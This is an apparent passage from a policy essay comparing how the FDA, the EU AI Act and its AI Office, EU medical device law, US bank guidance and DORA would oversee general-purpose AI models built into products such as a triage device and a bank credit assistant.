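The FDA could decide that ChatGPT Health is a device. The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that it should, because OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms and has not built the product to stop them. By itself, that argument is too broad, because it would mean that a general chatbot is intended for everything its users do with it. The work on urgency is better evidence because it involves a feature OpenAI chose to build. OpenAI could reply that telling people when to see a doctor is a safety measure, and that even a wellness product may suggest a medical evaluation.

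Neither exclusion clearly covers ChatGPT Health. The decision support exclusion is for professionals' tools, and the other is for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, which explaining a patient's laboratory results goes well beyond. Its regulatory status therefore depends on OpenAI's stated purpose and on whether the FDA accepts it. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes Martin Makary, speaking as FDA commissioner, telling companies that software "simply providing information" needs no FDA regulation unless they claim that it is medical grade. The Genus ruling stopped the FDA from applying drug rules to a product that is legally a device, but the agency can still choose which device makers to pursue. The August 2026 paper on generative AI does not change this, because it concerns products that already count as devices.

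The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a product is a medical device. It could challenge OpenAI if the company claimed more accuracy than it could support, or if its marketing as a whole left an impression that contradicted the disclaimer. But the FTC does not review products before sale, and an honestly described product can still give dangerous advice. *Emerging shadow health systems* finds a similar weakness in Europe, where consumer law mainly protects consumers' economic interests.

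States can enforce their own consumer laws. The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 relevant statutes in 48 states, mostly narrow ones about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Some of these statutes may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. States also license doctors, so one could in principle argue that a chatbot was practising medicine without a licence.

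Only the FDA's device rules would make OpenAI demonstrate that the product is safe and effective for giving this advice.

### Three routes to lighter rules

A model provider can disclaim medical use, as OpenAI does publicly for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's motive is not documented. The Petrie-Flom Center finds it plausible that the company was trying to avoid the definition of a device. The disclaimer could also be an honest warning, and it probably serves both purposes. OpenAI also sells a separate product to healthcare organisations. Its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, promotes "improved clinical answers". A company can thus offer clinical help to professionals, which may fall within the decision support exclusion, while telling consumers that its product is not for diagnosis.

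An integrator can also word its claims, or limit its product, to fit an exclusion. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers avoid explicit medical claims or present their products as wellness tools, though they name no companies and give no numbers. The market for mental health apps fits that account. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, cites estimates of tens of thousands of such apps, most of them sold as wellness products that the agency has not reviewed. By November 2025 the agency had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Many of the apps may really be for wellness, so these figures don't measure the extent of arbitrage.

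Some companies do seek FDA review. In March 2026 the FDA gave RecovryAI's patient-facing generative AI product a breakthrough designation, which offers developers of promising devices closer contact with reviewers. Such a company takes on the cost of FDA review while competing for attention with chatbots that have avoided it.

The remaining route is only a possibility: the provider and the integrator could each say the other is responsible. Suppose a fitness company builds an app on a model whose provider prohibits medical use. A customer describes chest pain, and the app tells him to rest. The provider says it never offered the model for medical advice, and the fitness company says it sold a wellness app and the model wrote the answer. If the FDA accepted both accounts of intended use, neither the model nor the app would be a medical device, so neither company would be a device maker.

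Most language models carry disclaimers against clinical use, and some integrators make only wellness claims for their products, but no public case seems to show a disclaimer and a wellness claim together defeating an investigation. The lobbying that Vaidya described was about who should be responsible for products that are already medical devices. ChatGPT Health is not an example either, because OpenAI made both the model and the product and so cannot shift responsibility to another company.

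### Should medical information need approval?

There is a good case for not regulating general chatbots as medical devices. People can also learn what symptoms might mean and when to get help from a textbook, a first-aid leaflet or a search engine. If the FDA regulated products by their output, it would struggle to explain why these were exempt. It also could not check every answer a general chatbot gives. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes Makary as saying of ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He did not think one inaccurate result was a reason to shut a service down.

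Regulation can also make products worse. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, argues that AI companies restrict their health products to lifestyle advice and managing chronic disease because better diagnosis would create a legal risk. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, similarly warned that under the 2022 guidance, developers might deliberately limit what doctors' software could do. Such limits could also hurt patients. Reis and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that people without regular primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice.

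The main reply is that a chatbot does more than a book. The Petrie-Flom Center contrasts ChatGPT Health with WebMD, a website that gives readers general medical information. ChatGPT Health applies medical knowledge to the user's own records, so its answer looks like a judgment about that person. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that regulators should treat chatbots that behave like therapists as medical devices because of what they do.

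This distinction is fair, and it suggests a narrower rule than regulating all output. The FDA could cover functions that take a person's own medical details and recommend what that person should do. This would exclude books and ordinary search results but cover ChatGPT Health, along with any general chatbot once someone typed in their symptoms. Search engines are no longer clearly separate from chatbots, since Google now shows an AI-written summary for more than half of medical searches, according to EMARKETER.

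The FDA would then have to review products with no fixed list of medical uses. Weissman and colleagues suggest better technical limits on what models will answer, separate rules for clinicians and bystanders, or a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support. Weissman finds the new authorisation exciting, but told Penn LDI he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a wide range of uses. The Congressional Research Service mentions a proposal to regulate generative AI more like a healthcare provider than a device. Because states license doctors, that approach might move part of the decision away from the FDA.

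## The European Union: the model to the AI Office, the product to its own authority

In the European Union, the model inside the triage device has its own regulator. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, puts one set of duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and another on companies that sell or use AI systems. The European Commission alone enforces the duties on models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the duties on systems.

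The Act calls both companies "providers". The model's developer is the provider of a model, and the triage company, an integrator, is the provider of a system.

### Duties on models and duties on systems

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build it into their products, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Some openly released models are exempt from part of these requirements. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. All these duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce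 them with fines since August 2026.

The European Commission can demand much deeper access to a model than the FDA can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models, allows it to demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model. It may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so the provider cannot see what the evaluators try.

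The duties for AI systems depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses outright and requires providers of chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. The heaviest duties are on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems adequately accurate and secure.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or how it is used. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The triage device qualifies on both grounds, because software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually needs a notified body's assessment under EU device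 law, and Annex III names emergency patient triage.

For high-risk AI in a medical device, the AI Act normally relies on the national authority that already supervises medical devices, so the same office would usually enforce both the Act and the medical device law. A country may choose a different authority.

### When the AI Office supervises the system as well

The original Article 75 of the Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if one provider had developed both the system and the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the article, and the new version has applied since August 2, 2026. It makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the AI Act for two groups of systems:

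1. Systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed the model and the system, or if two providers in the same undertaking did. In EU competition law an undertaking is an economic unit, such as a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls.
2. Systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

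There are four exceptions to the same-undertaking rule:

- systems related to products covered by any of the laws in Annex I;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
- systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, insofar as they fall under the Act's provision on financial supervisors;
- systems for the administration of justice.

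National authorities still supervise these systems. The exception for police and banks will seldom matter, because the same-undertaking rule covers a bank's system only if the bank or its group also developed the model. The exception for justice is narrower than the Annex III entry it comes from, which also covers systems meant to influence elections. The AI Office still supervises those systems if the same undertaking developed both the system and the model.

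None of the four exceptions applies to very large platforms and search engines. Read literally, the article would make the AI Office responsible for overseeing a medical AI system built into a very large platform, even though the device authority oversees the same system anywhere else.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If a hospital lets its staff use a developer's general chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the hospital.

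For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system, impose fines and take the system off the market. It must notify a country's national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to reply whether it will, which is a long time if the suspected fault is hurting people.

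### Three versions of the example

| Product | Authority for the model | Authority for the system | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent company's triage device | AI Office | National device authority | Unrelated companies made the model and the system |
| Model provider's own triage device | AI Office | National device authority | Medical devices are in Annex I |
| Model provider's own general chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | One company made both, and no exception applies |

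The independent company's device has the division of powers that the running example began with.

If the model provider sells the triage device itself, it would still answer to the AI Office for the model and to the device authority for the device, even if one team built both. This seems sensible, because the same authority oversees the device patients use, whoever makes it. The device authority is also better off than with an independent maker, because this manufacturer knows how the model works.

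The AI Office oversees the general chatbot for everything in the AI Act, but the chatbot's medical advice may still go unchecked. In the EU too, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. If the company does not offer the chatbot for a medical purpose, it is not a medical device and so is not a high-risk system on that ground. The AI Office could make sure that the chatbot tells people it is AI, but could not require clinical evidence for what it tells someone with chest pain.

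### Whether corporate structure can change the supervisor

The national authority supervises the triage device whether an independent firm, the model provider or a subsidiary sells it, because the device falls under the exception for Annex I products. A national authority would also supervise a talking bear, because toys are in Annex I too.

The регulator of a general chatbot can change when the company that built it is sold. Suppose an independent company builds a chatbot on another provider's model. National authorities supervise that chatbot in their own countries. If the model provider buys the company, the AI Office takes over supervision, even though the software hasn't changed. If the provider later sells the company, supervision returns to the national authorities.

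Under the old wording, a developer might have avoided the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. The words "same undertaking" were added to cover that arrangement. It will be harder to judge whether two companies form one economic unit when a model developer holds a minority stake in an integrator or has an exclusive contract with it.

An integrator can also come under the AI Office's supervision by modifying the model enough, because it would then have developed both the model and the system. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few integrators will come near that threshold with a leading model.

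Changing the supervisor is regulatory arbitrage only if the company gets lighter rules, and here the written rules stay the same. Enforcement could still differ. One company might prefer the AI Office to several national authorities with different views, while another might prefer a small national authority in the hope that nobody there understands its model. The new Article 75 has applied for only four months, and no company is publicly known to have reorganised because of it.

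A company has more to gain from changing the product's stated purpose. If the model provider renamed its triage device a "health companion", and the authorities accepted that it had no medical purpose, the AI Office would take over supervision from the device authority and the high-risk duties would no longer apply.

### How information about the model reaches the device's regulator

Article 53 of the AI Act already gives the triage company a right to some information. A model provider must give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. This includes the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation is compulsory for most models and goes directly to the device maker, whereas the model files that the FDA has proposed would be voluntary and the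 device maker could not read them.

The provider must keep this documentation up to date, but Article 53 sets no notice period for changes. A provider that released an update and its new documentation on the same morning might well comply, even though the triage company would have had no time to test the update.

The European Parliament and Council revised Article 25 to require the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. An authority can fine either of them for failing to do so. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

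This goes well beyond US device law, which puts the duty on the device maker alone. Its practical value will depend on what authorities accept as sufficient. The Act does not oblige a provider to supply device makers, and a large provider may try to satisfy everyone with standard terms.

A different part of Article 25 covers a company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot for triage. The original provider must give that company documentation, describe known failures and provide access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. It is fair that a company that has forbidden medical use should not have to support it, but the people adapting a chatbot for the riskiest purposes may then know the least about how it fails.

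Notified bodies may also need information that the triage company does not have. When other ways of checking a system have failed, the AI Act allows a notified body to request access to the trained model, including its parameters. A company that uses the model through an API cannot hand over the parameters, so the assessment could stop unless the company's agreement with the provider covers such a request.

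A national authority can also ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, the authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, and can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies within 30 days, and the authority must keep the information confidential. The 2026 amendments did not change this provision.

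No American regulator of the triage device has a comparable route, but the European one is narrow. The AI Office decides what is relevant, and it may not know enough about emergency medicine to recognise which details matter. A notified body cannot use the route, so it does not help with the assessment before sale. The paragraph also covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's rules on those do not yet apply. For now, a device authority that wants information about a model has to rely on device law, the manufacturer and voluntary help from the model's provider.

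### The bad update under European law

Suppose the update from the running example reaches a French hospital in 2029, when all these rules should apply. The device ranks a patient too low, and the triage company reports the incident to the French device authority.

A manufacturer that reports an injury under medical device law does not also have to report it under the AI Act. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. As a result, the AI Office does not automatically learn about injuries that its expertise in models might help it explain.

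The device authority can restrict the device at once. If it suspects the model is the cause and cannot get an answer from the triage company or the provider, it can ask the AI Office, and may learn within a month that the provider changed how the model handles long conversations. Article 75 does not require the AI Office to share that answer with the authorities responsible for the bear and the loan assistant. The Office could share it informally, and would be well placed to notice if several authorities asked about one model in the same month.

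Getting the provider to undo the update is harder, because an update can make a model worse without breaking the law. The Commission can order changes to a model if the provider has breached its duties, or if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. Even the emergency measures in its procedure, such as keeping a model off the market, require initial evidence of an infringement. A model that has become slightly worse at following instructions probably meets neither condition for ordering changes, unless the provider also failed to update its documentation.

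The triage company can lodge a complaint with the AI Office too, but it would need to allege an infringement. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must let the company give its views before deciding to close them.

European regulators would therefore probably find the cause of the fault, which the FDA might never do. They might then have to rely on the provider to fix it voluntarily, and on the device authority's power to keep the device out of hospitals until the provider does.

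### Two laws for one device

Most of the medical device industry's complaints are about having to satisfy two laws for one product. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires the triage company to manage risks, prove clinical performance and monitor the device after sale. The AI Act adds more requirements for the same software.

In June 2025 the EU's groups of national device and AI authorities published joint guidance on how device law and the AI Act fit together, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (MDCG 2025-6). The guidance is a set of questions and answers and is not legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explanation for makers of medical software, summarises the main points. Most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not raise their class under device law. A manufacturer can build the AI Act's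 requirements into its existing quality system, technical file, conformity assessment and monitoring, as long as it meets both laws in full.

How much the AI Act really repeats depends on the subject.

| Subject | Medical device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Required | Required, with attention to risks to fundamental rights |
| Clinical evidence | Required | No equivalent |
| Training and test data | Covered indirectly, through evidence of performance | Specific rules on quality and bias |
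| Automatic logs | No general rule | Required |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Required | Only for breaches of fundamental rights |

Risk management and monitoring overlap heavily. The rules on data and logs add new requirements. A log of every conversation would help anyone trying to find out when the triage device stopped asking about breathing. The data rules are harder to apply to this product because the company did not choose the model's training data and has only the provider's summary of it.

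Little of this is strictly duplicate review. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the triage company follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of that procedure. After sale, one national authority normally enforces both laws. The burden comes mainly from having to reconcile two sets of legal texts, standards and guidance.

Notified bodies that assess devices also need a designation under the AI Act, so they have to repeat some of the process. The European Parliament and Council reduced this repetition through amendments in July 2026. Existing device bodies must apply for the new designation by January 28, 2028, but they may assess AI requirements before they receive it if they have already passed certain checks on their competence and independence. The amendments also allow a single application and assessment where the product law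 provides for them.

### Switching off the overlap

The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit particular requirements of the AI Act for products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The Commission can limit a requirement if the product law already gives equal or better protection on that point and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block its decision.

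For the triage device, the risk management requirements are an obvious candidate for the Commission to limit, since device law already requires risk management in detail. The Commission may also limit the requirement for a written agreement with the model provider, but that would be a poor choice. Device law makes a manufacturer control its suppliers but does not put a matching duty on a company that only supplies a general-purpose model, so the protection would not be equivalent.

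By August 1, 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on meeting both laws with one set of processes. It must ask Europe's standards bodies for joint standards as well. If the guidelines and standards arrive on time and are well made, they could remove much of the paperwork without removing any requirement.

The legislators went further with machinery and moved it from Section A to Section B. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, alongside the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, which also include cars and aircraft, and the product law is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements.

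The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 25, which requires a written agreement with the model supplier.

The few provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in Section B also don't include a national authority's right to ask the AI Office about a model. Suppose a general-purpose model makes a factory robot behave dangerously. The model's provider would still owe documentation to the robot's maker, because that duty applies to models. But removing the overlap between the two laws would also have removed the machinery authority's formal route to the AI Office, unless someone creates a new one.

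### August 2028, or possibly earlier

The amendments delayed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply to AI in Annex I products from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. According to RAPS, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD considered this delay the most important part of the proposal for AI medical devices.

The triage device may have less time, because emergency triage is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the rules for those uses start on December 2, 2027. Under Article 43, a product that falls under both annexes now follows the assessment procedure in the product law, but the amendments do not settle which date applies to it. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

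Devices already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that the exemption covers further units of the same type and model of device, as long as the design stays the same. That works well for hardware, but the triage device's maker does not control the AI model inside it. If a new version of the AI model counts as a significant change, the model's provider could end the exemption by retiring the old version. The triage company would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements at a time the provider had chosen. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those for some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

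### Whether medical devices should move to Section B

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to abolish Section A. As IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) explains, every law in it would have joined the machinery law in Section B, including those on medical devices and diagnostic tests, and the assessment under device law would have become the main check on the AI in those products.

*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a separate procedure for AI in medical devices would repeat work that device law already requires and would not add any useful safety check. For example, a company that sells AI software to detect cancer in tissue samples must already show that the software is clinically valid and manage its safety for as long as it is in use. The paper makes the same argument about AI in continuous glucose monitors, where the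 risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

The point about risk is a good one, because the harm from a model losing track of instructions in triage depends on what the device does next, and a medical reviewer is the right person to judge that. The claim about a separate procedure is weaker, because Article 43 puts the AI requirements inside the device assessment. Whether the AI Act adds anything useful depends on the product. It may add little for a glucose monitor whose maker trained its own small model. For a triage device built on another company's model, it adds a written agreement and an authority that can ask questions about the model.

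Health Action International, which campaigns on health policy, makes the opposing case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned before the vote that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk duties, and it did not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would solve the problem. Its warning is most convincing for the period between the move and the new device rules. For machinery, legislators dealt with that period by setting a deadline and naming the articles the Commission must reproduce. A similar clause for medical devices would answer part of the objection, but it would not restore the link to the AI Office.

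Medical Device Network (2026) quoted an observer who welcomed the move but expected a "disorderly transition" before its benefits appeared.

National governments successfully opposed the change. In its newsletter on the deal, MedTech Europe reported that the Council's position, which kept the AI Act and device law side by side, had prevailed. It called the revision of device law the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) also expected the question to return in that revision.

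The Commission had already opened that second route on December 16, 2025, when it proposed a reform of device law. According to a European Parliament summary (2025), the reform aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers. It would also make device law the main framework for medical AI. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would update the safety requirements in device law, "taking into account" the AI Act. That sounds looser than the duty for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the relevant AI Act requirements.

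The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026, and adopted a position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that earn money from such checks, so it has a financial interest in the reform, as the manufacturers do.

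Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a text. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that their negotiations could begin around the end of the year. Until they finish, medical devices stay in Section A. The triage company has to prepare for rules that start in 2028, or perhaps in December 2027, without knowing which of the two laws will contain them.

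## Banks: supervising the supplier as well as the user

A bank that uses the credit assistant in the running example answers to its supervisor for the assistant's mistakes, much as a device maker answers to the FDA for the parts it buys. Financial law goes further than device law by letting regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom examine some of the companies that supply banks. Financial regulators in Europe expect these powers to cover developers of general-purpose models.

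### The bank answers for what it buys

The bank buys the assistant from an integrator, which runs it on another company's model. If the assistant misreads an application and the bank makes a bad loan, the supervisor holds the bank responsible. A bank can't hand its legal duties to a supplier, so it has a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully and check their work.

This rule can also change how suppliers behave. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives a British example. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. It requires a firm that outsources computing to make sure its supplier discloses anything that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the FCA, and gives the firm, its auditors and the FCA access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial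 customers.

Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work as well for AI. A bank may never hear about a model's weaknesses, partly because suppliers treat them as confidential. The paper also says banks have an incentive not to monitor their AI closely, because doing so produces evidence of their own breaches, and if they barely look they can plausibly say they didn't know.

### US guidance: generative AI excluded, with a promise to ask about it

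American supervisors have long advised banks on "model risk", the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the 2011 guidance on this risk. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies define models as complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance covers developing, testing, validating and monitoring models, including those that a bank buys.

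The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about how banks use them.

Generative AI is therefore outside the model-risk guidance, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that banks' use of it remains subject to general expectations for risk management and governance. The exclusion also matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies will criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. Banks still have little guidance on AI, and an opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk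 leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must sort out many concerns by themselves, especially about agents.

The agencies' guidance could cover one part of a product and leave out another. Suppose the credit assistant uses a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from the file, and a conventional scoring model turns them into a probability of default. The guidance covers the scoring model, which produces a quantitative estimate, but not the language model that supplies its inputs. A bank could validate the scoring model on clean data and find nothing wrong while the language model was supplying invented incomes.

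The same three agencies issued separate guidance on suppliers in June 2023. It applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another company, including the supply of a language model. It covers planning the arrangement, investigating the supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring performance and ending the relationship. The agencies expect more care when the activity is critical to the bank. Like the model-risk guidance, this guidance does not have the force of law. The two documents give American banks a good deal of guidance on buying a language model but very little on checking whether it is accurate.

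### The Bank Service Company Act

The three agencies can also examine a bank's supplier directly. The Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, lets a federal banking agency regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, to the same extent as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. These include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. Congress was thinking of tasks like sorting cheques, but reading loan files and drafting assessments also seem to fit the description.

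The Act applies to a supplier because of the service it provides. Nobody has to show that the supplier matters to the financial system, so a start-up with one bank as a customer can be covered. The bank must notify its agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. The agencies do not designate suppliers, so there is no public list of them.

The Act is less clear about sanctions. The agencies can issue orders to carry out its purposes, but when the supplier is independent, their strongest option is often to press the bank to fix the arrangement or end it.

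The Act makes no special provision for AI. A provider that sold its model directly to a bank for this kind of work would probably be covered. But in the running example, the provider's contract is with the integrator, not the bank. The Act covers services that a bank has others perform "by contract or otherwise", and an agency could argue that this includes services by a supplier's supplier. The provider could argue that it performs no services for the bank.

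### DORA: critical suppliers in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms. It also gives the EU's three financial authorities direct oversight of the technology suppliers they jointly designate as critical. The three authorities are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

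The authorities consider four things before they designate a supplier:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- how far firms depend on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

A supplier cannot easily avoid supervision by rearranging its business, because the authorities treat a corporate group as a whole and also count firms that depend on the supplier indirectly, through a subcontractor. A developer that sold its model only through integrators could still come under supervision.

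In the running example, the last criterion would probably cause the most argument. An integrator can connect its software to a rival model quite quickly. But Xu and Wu found that even successive versions of one company's model became reliably worse on some questions, so a bank that switched to another company's model would have to retest the whole assistant.

DORA also regulates the contract between a bank and its supplier. When a service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must accept inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor. It must also agree to keep the service running for an adequate period while the bank moves to another supplier. Anthropic's standard 60 days' notice before retiring a model might not give a bank enough time to move.

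Each designated supplier has one lead overseer, which can demand documents, question the supplier's representatives, and inspect its premises and systems. The overseer may inspect outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's own authority does not object. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or its financial customers will no longer be allowed to use it. Even so, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that control over the big cloud companies could be limited.

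A supplier that obstructs supervision by refusing to provide information, accept an inspection or report on what it has done can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €1 million a day. Over six months that comes to about €180 million, or about half a per cent of its annual turnover.

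The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The threat of losing every bank in a country would be harder for a supplier to ignore than bad publicity.

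On November 18, 2025, the authorities published their first list of 19 suppliers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes cloud, data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not.

At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The officials gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that DORA could "eventually" reach these companies.

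For now, DORA's overseers can examine a general-purpose model only as part of a cloud company's service. Google sells access to its own models through Google Cloud, so an overseer could ask about a model that banks use that way. Amazon also sells access to other developers' models. An overseer could examine how Amazon delivers such a model to banks, but it does not directly oversee the developer, which decides when to change the model.

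### Choosing a lead overseer by adding up assets

DORA chooses among the three authorities by comparing the assets of the financial firms that use a designated supplier. Each authority's total is the sum of the total assets on the individual balance sheets of the firms it is responsible for. The authority with the largest total becomes the lead overseer, even if its total is less than half of the three combined.

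The figures below are invented and show one supplier's customers in billions of euros.

| Situation | Banks (EBA) | Insurers and pensions (EIOPA) | Securities firms (ESMA) | Lead overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 (50%) | 700 (39%) | 200 (11%) | EBA |
| An insurer with 250 starts using the supplier | 900 (44%) | 950 (46%) | 200 (10%) | EIOPA |
| A bank with 80 then does the same | 980 (46%) | 950 (45%) | 200 (9%) | EBA |

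The banks start €200 billion ahead in assets, so the lead moves to EIOPA once insurers add more than that and the banks add nothing. The number of customers, how much they spend and what they use the supplier for make no difference. Even if the new insurer used the model only to summarise the minutes of its meetings, all €250 billion of its assets would count. The wording also seems to favour firms that hold assets themselves. A fund manager's own balance sheet can be tiny compared with the money it manages for clients, so ESMA may seldom take the lead.

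The authorities already have much of what they need to apply the rule. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities began the first round of designations by collecting these registers. DORA requires a new list of critical providers every year, which would be a good time to check whether a lead should change.

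Two people who add up the same balance sheets should get the same answer, whereas the FDA's primary mode of action test depends on judgement and did not produce an answer at step 2 for the medicated contact lens.

Assets are a poor guide to which regulator understands the danger. Suppose securities firms let the supplier's model place trades by itself, while banks use it only to draft letters. The worst risk would lie in ESMA's field, but the EBA would lead because banks have more assets. Step 2 of the FDA's test has a similar weakness because it ignores risk.

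This is tolerable under DORA because less depends on which authority is the lead overseer. Every lead overseer applies the same law with the same powers, and works with a joint team that includes staff from all three authorities and from national supervisors. A supplier therefore has much less to gain from having EIOPA instead of the EBA than Genus had from the choice between drug and device, which affected its costs enough to be worth a lawsuit.

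The arithmetic also needs a common unit. Total assets are a reasonable measure for banks and insurers, but would be useless for comparing a bank with a hospital or a toy maker. DORA uses arithmetic only to choose the lead overseer. Deciding whether a supplier is critical is more important and involves a good deal of judgement.

### The UK's critical third parties

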